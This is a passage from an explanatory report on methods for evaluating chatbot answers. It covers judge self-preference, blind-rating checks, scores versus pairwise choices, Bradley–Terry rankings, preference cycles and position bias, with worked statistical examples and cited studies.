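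Other judges are a convenient but imperfect reference. If most of them overrate long answers, a judge that rates them fairly will seem to underrate its own long answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by the majority would remain in the consensus. Human ratings avoid this circularity, although people have biases too.

Questions with checkable answers allow a cleaner test of whether a judge model favors its own answers. The researcher takes pairs in which the judge's own answer is wrong and a rival's is right, and counts how often the judge picks its own. The researcher then compares this with how often the judge picks a third model's wrong answer over a right one. If the two rates are equal, the judge is bad at the subject but doesn't favor its own answers.

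Even this test can count a shared belief as self-preference. A judge that believes the false account of lift in answer B will write something similar itself, and it will choose B over A even if a rival wrote B. The third model's wrong answers should therefore contain the same errors as the judge's own.

A judge might favour its own text because it recognises the text as its own, or because it finds that kind of text easy to predict. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence for each. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng trained models to get better at recognising their own output and found that the models' preference for it grew too. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges gave higher scores than people did to text the judges found more predictable, whether or not the judges had written it. Recognition therefore doesn't seem necessary, though it may add to the effect. Chae and colleagues found no self-preference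 for unlabelled sets of ready-made sentences, which fits both explanations because those sets had no personal style to recognise or find familiar.

If self-preference depended on recognition, a designer could fix it by disguising the text. But if familiarity is enough, any judge will favour writing like its own, even when a rival model wrote it. Using a judge from another company then helps less than hoped, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. When Sun and colleagues trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

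Zhang and colleagues correct for familiarity directly. They have the judge write its own answer to each prompt, then measure how closely each competing answer resembles it. A small neural network uses those similarities, among other features, to adjust how each verdict affects the models' scores. They train the network to bring the judges closer to their average. On 100 new prompts that people had also rated, the average correlation between the judges' rankings and human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Agreement with people is better evidence than agreement among judges, but the method can't remove a bias that people and models share.

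### Asking raters to guess

A study's designer can check whether a rating was blind by asking the raters who they think wrote each answer, with "don't know" as an option. The designer asks after the raters have given their judgments, because the question makes people look for clues. If the guesses are right more often than chance, some raters probably recognised the source. The designer can then recalculate the result using only the raters who guessed wrong or didn't know.

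Suppose that 200 people each compare an AI's answer with a person's, and that 80 of them, or 40%, choose the AI's. Asked afterwards which answer came from the AI, they reply as follows:

| Guess | Raters | Chose the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 88 | 16 (18%) |
| Wrong | 72 | 48 (67%) |
| Don't know | 40 | 16 (40%) |

Of the 160 raters who guessed, 88 (55%) were right. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so chance could easily produce this result. Yet raters who identified the AI's answer mostly rejected it, while those who took it for a person's mostly chose it. Among the 112 who were wrong or didn't know, 64 (57%) chose the AI's answer. These figures alone don't show that prejudice kept the AI's answer from winning a majority overall.

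The same table can arise even if no rater recognises the source. Suppose a fifth of the raters say they don't know the source, regardless of which answer they preferred. Of the rest, 96 preferred the person's answer and 64 preferred the AI's. If three quarters of each group assume that a person wrote the answer they preferred, 72 of the 96 guess right but only 16 of the 64 do. That gives 88 right guesses and 72 wrong ones, as in the table. These raters inferred the source from their preference, and their beliefs about the source did not affect that preference. Leaving out everyone who guessed right removes mostly people who preferred the person's answer, which raises the AI's share from 40% to 57%. The 57% is therefore an artefact, and the original 40% was correct. Drug trials have the same problem, because patients who feel better tend to guess that they got the drug.

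The recalculated figure alone is therefore weak evidence, particularly when overall accuracy is close to chance. Raters who say they don't know the source are somewhat safer to rely on, but they may also be the ones who paid least attention. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps. "It called itself Claude" is a sign that the output revealed its source, while "it was much better written" may just restate the rater's judgment of quality.

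A better design gives the guessing to a separate group, who see the same pairs and never say which answer they prefer. If some of them recognise the source and the others guess at random, then

share who recognised the source = 2 × (share of right guesses) − 1

If 60% of raters guess the source correctly, about 20% recognised it. The designer can combine this figure with results from a labelled experiment to estimate how much recognition shifts the outcome. In Haverals and Martin's study, true labels lowered the share of people choosing GPT-4's passage by 7.5 points. If a fifth of blind raters recognised the source and reacted as those people did, the result would shift by about 1.5 points. The estimate is rough, since many raters will suspect the source without being certain, but the designer can use it to judge whether recognition could plausibly change which answer wins.

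When raters choose from a list of models, the accuracy expected from chance is harder to work out. The proper baseline multiplies how often raters name each model by how often that model was the writer, and adds up the results. Suppose ChatGPT wrote 40% of the answers and four other models wrote 15% each. A rater who can't tell the models apart, but names ChatGPT 70% of the time and divides the other guesses equally, will be right 32.5% of the time on average. That would look like skill if the baseline were assumed to be 20% because the list has five models.

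When the judge is a model, the designer can ask it to guess the source in a new conversation that doesn't include its verdict. This keeps the verdict from influencing the guess, but a model that associates good writing with itself may still label the better-looking answer as its own. A score at chance on this test also doesn't rule out self-preference, because familiar text can sway a judge's verdict even when the judge can't identify the source.

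## Scoring one answer or choosing between two

Hiding the names limits what raters know about an answer, but the designer still has to decide whether to ask them for a score, such as 1 to 7, or a choice between two answers. The two formats capture different things about both the rater and the answer.

### What goes into a score

A simple model treats a score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the answer + leniency of the rater + noise

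Quality here means the average score the answer would get from everyone who might have rated it. Leniency is how far one rater's scores tend to be above or below other people's. Noise is everything else that affects a score, such as a moment's inattention.

Suppose the correct wing answer, A, is worth 5 and the wrong one, B, is worth 4. A harsh rater with a leniency of −1 scores A and gives it a 4. A lenient rater with a leniency of +1 scores B and gives it a 5. B comes out a point ahead, although both raters would have thought A the better answer. If the harsh rater had compared the two, A would have seemed worth 4 and B worth 3. To the lenient rater they would have seemed worth 6 and 5. Either rater would have picked A. The algebra is short:

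(quality of A + leniency + noise₁) − (quality of B + leniency + noise₂) = quality of A − quality of B + (noise₁ − noise₂)

When one rater compares two answers, the rater's leniency affects both equally and cancels out. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, and that leniency across raters and the noise in each judgment both follow normal curves with a standard deviation of one point. A will then score higher than B about 69% of the time if different raters score them, while one rater comparing the two will pick A about 76% of the time.

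Asking a rater to choose between two answers cancels out only their general leniency or harshness. A rater who is harsh about hedging in particular will still mark down answer A if only A hedges, and this affects their choice. The designer can also correct for general leniency without a comparison, by having the same rater score both answers, subtracting each rater's average from their scores, or averaging over enough raters that the harsh and lenient ones balance out.

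Having one rater score everything works only if the rater's leniency stays constant, and it may not. *You are an expert annotator* (2024), a paper on rating the intensity of emotions in text, notes that raters may change what they take a number to mean after seeing more examples. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) asked crowd workers to rate how positive or negative English words and short phrases were on a nine-point scale, and showed them 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of cases the worker's second score differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average. Scores changed more often after longer gaps. This fits a gradual shift in how workers used the scale, though workers who saw a term again after ten minutes may have remembered their first answer.

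Raters also tend to use only part of the scale. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a public sample of 480 chatbot answers that GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, had scored between 0 and 1. It gave 61% of them exactly 0.85, and 86% of them 0.85 or more. GPT-5, a stronger model whose scores served as the reference, gave only 48% of them 0.85 or more.

This kind of crowding turns real differences into ties. GPT-4.1-nano gave both answers the same score in 23 of the sample's 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the other 26, it agreed with GPT-5 about the better answer 22 times. Sood concludes that such a judge is better at ordering answers than at measuring them. But 18 of those 22 agreements came from pairs in which one answer was from a deliberately unhelpful version of the model, which any judge ought to spot. In the other eight untied pairs, the judge agreed with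 GPT-5 only four times. Sood also worked out the winners from separate scores, so the judge never compared two answers directly. The sample is good evidence of crowding, but it can't show whether asking the judge to choose between two answers would have helped.

A finer scale might reduce crowding, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad warn that too many points can overwhelm raters and make them less consistent.

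### From choices to a ranking

To turn choices into a measurement, an analyst needs a rule for how often the better answer should lose. The leniency model supplies most of it. A rater picks A whenever the difference in quality is larger than the noise working against it:

P(A beats B) = P(noise₂ − noise₁ < quality of A − quality of B)

If the noise follows a normal curve, this gives Thurstone's law of 1927. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the difference in noise follows a logistic curve, which has nearly the same bell shape but a much simpler formula. The chance that a logistic quantity falls below x is 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With θ for the strength of each model or answer, that gives

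P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Writing p for e^θ turns it into something easier to use by hand:

P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A model with p = 4 should therefore beat a model with p = 1 four times out of five.

Suppose raters compare three models, X, Y and Z, 150 times for each pair, with no ties. Each row shows how often one model beat the others:

| | Beat X | Beat Y | Beat Z | Total wins |
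|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | – | 105 | 115 | 220 |
| **Y** | 45 | – | 105 | 150 |
| **Z** | 35 | 45 | – | 80 |

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make these results most probable. At those strengths, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually had. A program can start with every p equal to 1 and repeatedly apply

new p = total wins ÷ sum over opponents of [comparisons with that opponent ÷ (own p + opponent's p)]

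The first pass gives 1.47 for X, 1 for Y and 0.53 for Z, and further passes converge to the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. At that ratio, X should win four sixths of its 150 comparisons with Y (100) and four fifths of its 150 with Z (120). The total of 220 matches the table. The individual pairs fit less exactly, since X actually beat Y 105 times and Z 115 times.

The model can also rank items that raters never compared with each other. If raters had compared X with Y and Y with Z, but never X with Z, it could still rank X relative to Z. A site like Arena needs this because the 427 AI models on its text leaderboard make 90,951 possible pairs.

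Only the ratios between strengths affect the predictions, so values of 40, 20 and 10 predict the same results as 4, 2 and 1, and the scale has to be set by convention. Chatbot Arena fixed Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points and rated the other models relative to it, using a scale from chess on which a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. On that scale, X would score 120 points above Y and 241 above Z. The site counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each model.

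### What a comparison leaves out

Scores from comparisons have no fixed zero, so three models that always give wrong answers can produce the same table as three excellent ones. Sood argues for comparisons in most cases but accepts that they are not enough when a model must meet an absolute safety threshold.

The gaps between fitted strengths measure how reliably raters can tell two answers apart, which isn't the same as how much better one of them is. If two answers are identical except for a misspelt word in one, and every rater notices it, the clean answer wins every time and the fitted gap is infinite. If one of two answers recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but only half the raters notice and the other half split evenly, the safe answer wins 75% of the time. Those are odds of three to one, so the gap looks modest. With scores, the raters who noticed the dangerous dose could have given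 that answer a 1.

Choices can also contradict each other when combined, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks answer A above B above C, a second ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the panel has no favourite. Average scores can't form such a cycle because numbers have an order, so they can't show this kind of disagreement even when it exists.

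A single model judge can produce cycles too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model behaves somewhat like the panel of three, in that its choice may reflect a different underlying order of preference each time someone asks. Position bias can also cause cycles. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will produce one if it sees A before B, B before C and C before A.

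In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) counted cycles in the preferences of two judge models that were already old at the time. They took answers to the same instructions from trios of models and had each judge compare every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, depending on the trio, with the highest rate where all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 21% to 23%, little better than the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each pair. Position bias can't fully explain the cycles, since each judge saw both orders, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it is a partial cause.

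Newer model judges vary in how often their preferences form cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which collects preferences between long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), more capable models tended to produce fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 across twenty models on material from the question site Quora. Leaving out the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. These results are all for model judges, and human raters could well be more or less consistent.

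A Bradley–Terry fit can hide a cycle. Suppose X had beaten Y in 146 of 150 comparisons, Y had beaten Z in 146 of 150, and Z had beaten X in 76 of 150, a narrow majority. The total wins for X, Y and Z would still be 220, 150 and 80, so the fit would give the same strengths as before and predict that X should beat Z 80% of the time. The designer would have to look at the results for each pair to notice the cycle.

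Cycles distort rankings more visibly when a designer compares every model with one fixed opponent, which takes fewer comparisons than pairing them all with each other. In the altered table, X ranks far above Z when Y is the opponent, but Z ranks far above Y when X is the opponent. AlpacaEval, a popular automatic test, uses a fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues found no outright cycles among its models after averaging over all the instructions, but the ranking still changed with the choice of opponent. When they compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

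Even without cycles, a ranking gives neighbouring models separate places even when the votes don't establish which is better. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the smallest set whose removal would change the top model. They found that removing just two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview from first place to second and GPT-4-1106-preview from second to first.

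Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry fit because each vote affects the estimated strengths in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected results. If the fit gives the favourite a 95% chance of winning, that gap is 0.05 when it wins and 0.95 when it loses. The voters may have clicked the wrong button, or they may have preferred those answers.

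Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. Their result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so first place meant very little, but it doesn't show that the whole ranking was arbitrary. Scoring answers one at a time wouldn't prevent this, because two models with nearly equal average scores would swap just as easily. Better data may make the leader harder to change. On MT-bench, where experts judged six models' answers to 80 carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

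### Whether people are more accurate when they compare

Subtracting a person's scores for two items shows which one they rated higher and by how much, so in principle scores should never do worse than choices. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested whether this holds for people. They ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers. Some workers gave a number for every item, while others saw the same items in pairs and chose the one with the higher value. To compare the two groups, the researchers converted each worker's numbers into choices.

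| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Time comparing | Time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
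| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error figures show how often workers disagreed with each other. The times are medians for the whole task.

Comparing was more accurate and faster every time. Leniency can't explain this, because the researchers subtracted scores from the same worker, which cancels out that worker's general leniency. The scores themselves must have been noisier. Shah and colleagues infer that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Someone may not know how many miles Denver is from Boston and still be sure that it is further away than Chicago. This would also help to explain why people's scores and choices often favour different chatbot answers, as Bansal and colleagues found. But the advantage of comparing was small in the two tasks most like rating chatbot answers,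 at five percentage points for search results and two for taglines.

Less noise per judgment doesn't settle the matter, because each choice also carries less information than a score. Shah and colleagues worked out the trade-off mathematically. Suppose raters make n judgments in total, spread evenly over d items. The noise in a score has standard deviation σ_s, and the noise in a comparison has standard deviation σ_c. The researchers asked how large the average squared error in the estimated qualities would be in the worst case, using the best possible method of estimation:

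error from scores = σ_s² × d/n

error from comparisons = somewhere between 0.0008κ × σ_c² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ_c² × d/n

Here κ is at most 0.25 and depends on how much the items differ in quality relative to the noise. It shrinks when the items differ greatly, because if the same item always wins, the comparisons provide little information about the size of the gap.

Both formulas contain the factor d/n, so doubling the number of judgments halves both errors, and adding items raises both in proportion. The better format therefore depends on how noisy the two kinds of judgment are and how much the items differ, not on the size of the study. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

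The theorem is less helpful for deciding a particular case because its bounds are so far apart. Even with κ at its maximum, it guarantees that comparisons are better only if their noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores. It guarantees that scores are better only if comparisons are about seventy times as noisy. Almost every real task falls between these bounds, so Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few judgments of each kind on items with known answers and measuring the noise directly.

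They also tried both formats on their own data, estimating the true values from five workers' responses at a time. For city distances, the squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with scores. For piano notes, the figures were 0.44 and 0.51. For spelling mistakes, where comparisons had been only slightly less noisy, they were 0.36 and 0.35, so scores were about equal or slightly better.

### Formats between a score and a choice

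The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so comparing many items pair by pair takes a lot of judgments. Best–worst choice takes fewer. The rater sees four items and picks the best and the worst, which settles five of the six possible pairs, all but the order of the middle two. An item's final score is the share of times raters picked it as best minus the share of times they picked it as worst.

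Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best–worst choice with a nine-point scale on 3,207 words and phrases, collecting about 64,000 judgments in each format. They repeatedly split each format's judgments into two random halves and measured how closely the halves agreed in ranking the terms. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst choice and 0.95 for the scale, and best–worst choice reached 0.95 with only about 30% as many judgments as the scale. The difference was much larger for awkward phrases, such as positive phrases that contain a negation ("nothing wrong"), where the correlation was 0.79 with best–worst choice and 0.17 with the scale.

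These figures count judgments but don't measure the effort each one takes. Reading four words takes a moment, but reading four chatbot answers to find the best and the worst might take ten minutes, so making fewer judgments might not save any time. Even perfect agreement between two halves of a panel doesn't rule out a bias they share.

In *RankME*, Novikova and colleagues (2018) tested a version of side-by-side scoring on sentences that three computer systems had written from structured data. Some raters used an ordinary six-point scale. Others used magnitude estimation, in which a reference sentence has a fixed number, such as 100, and the rater gives 200 to a sentence that seems twice as good. A third format, RankME, used magnitude estimation but showed the outputs of all three systems together. The table gives the agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect and a value near 0 means hardly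 any:

| Criterion | Six-point scale | Magnitude, one at a time | Magnitude, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Each criterion in its own task* | | | |
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| *All criteria in one task* | | | |
| Naturalness | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| Overall quality | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

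Showing the outputs together accounts for only part of the rise in agreement on naturalness from 0.12 to 0.42, because the type of scale also changed. Comparing the two magnitude formats is fairer, and between them agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.42. This gain also depended on asking about one criterion at a time. When raters judged all the criteria at once, agreement on naturalness and overall quality was poor in every format, and the plain six-point scale did best on informativeness. A designer who shows answers side by side but asks five questions about them at once may get little benefit.

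Raters don't have to see every system's output at once. Novikova's three systems came from a contest described in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019). The organisers used RankME to rank all 21 systems, showing raters five outputs at a time and allowing ties.

In all these experiments, crowd workers rated short texts. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) worked with professional translators and longer passages, and separated the effect of seeing two texts from the effect of choosing between them. The translators used three formats. In separate error marking, they saw one translation and marked each mistake with its type and severity, and the researchers calculated a score from these marks. In side-by-side error marking, they did the same with two translations in view.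 In side-by-side choice, they only said whether one translation was better than the other, much better, or about the same. The same three translators judged each passage in every format.

| | Separate error marking | Side-by-side error marking | Side-by-side choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
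| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was barely higher when raters chose a winner than when they marked each text separately. It rose clearly only when they marked errors with both texts in view, and only for German. Low agreement is not surprising, because Song and colleagues deliberately picked pairs of systems that were close in quality.

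The ties point to a fault in separate marking. When two translations contained the same mistake, translators working separately marked the same stretch of text in both only 27% of the time for Chinese and 45% for German. Side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. A mistake that a translator marks in one text and overlooks in the other creates a difference that isn't there, so some of the missing ties were probably real ones. (Model judges have the opposite trouble with choices, and hardly ever declare a tie.)

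Consistency also rose for pairs of translations that the translators had not seen together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese and from 46% to 64% for German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations had sharpened the translators' standards. But the translators marked translations separately in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so another year of practice may explain some of the improvement, including for pairs they did see together.

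The format made almost no difference to how the systems ranked. All three formats gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs of systems, and in the tenth the simple choice favoured the other system by a margin that could easily be due to chance. The researchers estimate that simple choice costs about a third less than separate error marking, so it is the better option when the only goal is to find out which system is better. Error marking with two translations shown at a time is worth paying for when the goal is to find out what is wrong with a translation.

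In both side-by-side formats, translators agreed most on the shortest passages. Song and colleagues think longer texts are harder to compare. The passages averaged about 32 English words in one set and 72 in the other. Many chatbot answers are several times longer, so comparing them side by side may help less.

Some qualities don't suit comparison. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) wanted people to judge whether a chatbot's reply was a reasonable way to continue a conversation. In pilot studies, they asked raters which of two replies was more reasonable. Raters struggled because they thought of a reply as either reasonable or not, and had no good way to rank two reasonable replies. The researchers concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and reduce agreement, so they used a yes-or-no score.

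## Order of presentation

Position bias can affect any comparison of two answers. A designer can detect it by showing the rater the same two answers again in the opposite order. If the rater now prefers the other answer, the order probably determined the choice.

### Order effects in model judges

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT judge pairs of answers to 80 questions. One answer in each pair came from Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, and the other from ChatGPT or the weaker Alpaca-13B. The judges scored both answers from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won.

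| Judge | Vicuna's rival | Vicuna's wins when first | Vicuna's wins when second | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 questions when Vicuna's answers came first and on 66 when they came second, even though the judge had been instructed not to let the order affect it. The judge gave each answer its own score, so position bias can affect side-by-side scoring too.

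*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a harder test, with pairs of nearly identical answers produced by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75.0% of pairs, but on only 11.2% after the researchers renamed the two assistants, so much of its apparent position bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A".

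Newer judges are generally less affected by answer order, but there are exceptions. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models, the latest from March 2026, on MT-bench with the answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.2 percentage points away from an even split, while the small Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Twelve of the 21 models were within 5 points. GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points away, further than the two-year-old GPT-4o, but the researchers had switched off its reasoning, which may have affected the result.

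A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on half the prompts and whichever comes second on the other half has no overall preference for either position, yet all its verdicts depend on the order. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted reversals for sixteen of the judges. The median reversal rate was 9% on MT-bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed less often on the harder set.

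Asking a judge again in the same order doesn't expose its order bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased judge, was also among the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

A designer cannot measure order bias once and reuse the figure, because the bias varies between tasks and models. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second answer on MT-bench and towards the first on a set of software tasks. In *PerSo* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, twelve of fifteen models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three picked the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time.

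A fixed order can also make a judge look more or less accurate than it is. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), a model judge agreed with human labels 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second.

### Close answers

When the order of the answers was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its verdict on nearly half the pairs comparing Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 5% of those comparing Vicuna with Alpaca. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were unstable when the two answers' scores differed by a point or less, and fairly stable when they differed by three points or more. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern across fifteen judges, and that consistency had little to do with the answers' length. However, in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025), a model's consistency in comparing scientific papers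 rose only weakly with the gap between the papers' review scores.

This can happen even if the judge is equally biased on every pair. Suppose that coming first always adds 0.42 to an answer's log-odds of winning. If two answers are equally good, swapping them changes either one's chance of winning from about 60% to about 40%. If one answer is good enough to win 95% of the time with no order effect, swapping changes its chance from about 97% to about 93%, so the same bias rarely changes the winner. Order therefore matters most between neighbours on a leaderboard, which are the models people most need a ranking to separate.

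### Human raters

There is much less evidence on people. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of human preferences for training reward models, found that annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1 percentage points. They may have been influenced by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers, in which case the annotators could have been right. The paper calls the effect small compared with the 25% to 75% reported for model judges. That comparison is unfair to the models because their figures come from Zheng's comparisons of nearly identical answers, where order can have the most influence.

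*PARIKSHA* (2024) compared answers in several languages and repeated a random tenth of its comparisons with the answers swapped. On average, people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time, and so did the model judge. Order effects and ordinary inconsistency together therefore changed fewer than 10% of verdicts. If the same people saw both copies, some may have repeated their first verdict from memory.

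Neither result says much about people who compare two long answers of nearly equal quality, where the effect ought to be largest.

### Order effects in single scores

Raters who score one answer at a time still score answers in sequence, and each answer can affect the score of the next. Suppose the hedged wing answer deserves a 5 but follows a superb explanation of something else. A rater may give it a 4 because of contrast, the effect that Thurstone described for handwriting. The rater could also score it too high, if they have just typed a 7 and start from that number.

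The previous answer can affect how a rater scores the next one. If every rater sees the answers in the same order, each answer always follows the same one and this error doesn't average out. A new random order for each rater spreads the error across all the answers. It also lets the designer estimate the error's size by comparing the scores an answer got after strong answers with those it got after weak ones. A model judge that scores each answer in a new conversation has no previous answer to react to.

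A judge that scores one answer at a time still reads a marking scheme, and the layout of that scheme can also create a position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a text and a list of five scores, each with a description, and asked them to pick one score, as in a multiple-choice question. They rotated the list through ten orders so that every score appeared in every place equally often. A judge that ignored the layout would then pick each place 20% of the time.

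On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the summary in last place 31.4% of the time and the one in first place 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options didn't remove the bias. The bias was usually weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

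When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. In the worst case, a criterion's average score moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale depending on its position in the list.

These shifts can change which answer ranks first. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once using the standard order of options and once using the average over all ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias, still changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, so position bias alone can't explain the changes. When four answers have nearly the same score, almost any disturbance can change which one ranks first. Averaging over a few random orders is a precaution that takes little extra compute. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement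 that ten did.

### Balancing the order

Raters should see each pair only once, with the two answers in random order. A rater who sees the pair again in reverse order may remember the first verdict, so the order has to be balanced across many raters. The software picks the order separately for each rater and pair and stores it with the vote.

A model judge can start afresh, so it can judge every pair in both orders:

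1. Show the judge answer A followed by answer B, and record its verdict.
2. Open a new conversation and show B followed by A. Keep the rest of the prompt the same, so that "Assistant A" still names whichever answer comes first.
3. Translate the second verdict from places back to answers.
4. Average the two results.

This doubles the number of judgments, and the gain in accuracy is often modest. Wang and colleagues compared six readings of each pair in a single, randomly chosen order with three readings in each order. GPT-4's agreement with the majority of three human raters rose from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%. Each gain amounts to between one and three of the 80 questions. *LCES* (2025) used models to mark essays. Correcting for order raised the small Mistral-7B's agreement with human marks from 0.510 to 0.536 on one set of essays, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.648 to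 0.645.

*JudgeLM* (2023) dismisses judging each pair twice, once in each order, as a compromise that doesn't make the judge more reliable. It instead trains a judge on copies of each example with the answers swapped. The criticism is partly fair, because swapping keeps an answer from benefiting from its position but can't help a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge, such as why a wing produces lift.

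### A position term in the Bradley–Terry model

If the designer has recorded the order of every comparison, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate the effect of position along with the strengths:

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + γ × s

Here s is 1 if A was presented first and −1 if it was presented second. Raters favour the answer presented first if γ is positive and the one presented second if γ is negative.

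Suppose 100 raters see the two wing answers with A first and 70 of them choose A. Another 100 see A second, and 50 choose it. The log-odds are ln(70/30) = 0.85 in the first group and ln(50/50) = 0 in the second, so with θ for the difference in strength:

θ + γ = 0.85

θ − γ = 0

Adding the equations gives θ = 0.42, and subtracting them gives γ = 0.42. With no order effect, A would win 1/(1 + e^(−0.42)) of the time, or about 60%. With only 100 raters in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 53% to 67%.

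Both orders are necessary because, as *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows, one order can't separate preference from position. With only the first group, A's 70% could mean that A is much better and order has no effect, or that the answers are equally good and raters strongly favour whichever comes first.

In this example, averaging 70% and 50% also gives 60%, so the model adds little when the order is balanced and the bias is moderate. The two methods give different results when the bias is severe. If A won 95% of the time when shown first and 20% when shown second, the average would be 57.5%, but the model would estimate A's order-free win rate at about 69%. Averaging still picks the right winner but shows a smaller lead.

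The position term is most useful when the order is unbalanced. A's raw win rate would have been 68% if nine tenths of the raters had seen it first, and 52% if nine tenths had seen it second. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, report such an imbalance in data from MT-bench, where Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first. They estimated a position term of −0.165 and concluded that the judges favoured the answer shown second. But their 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, so the data are also compatible with no overall preference.

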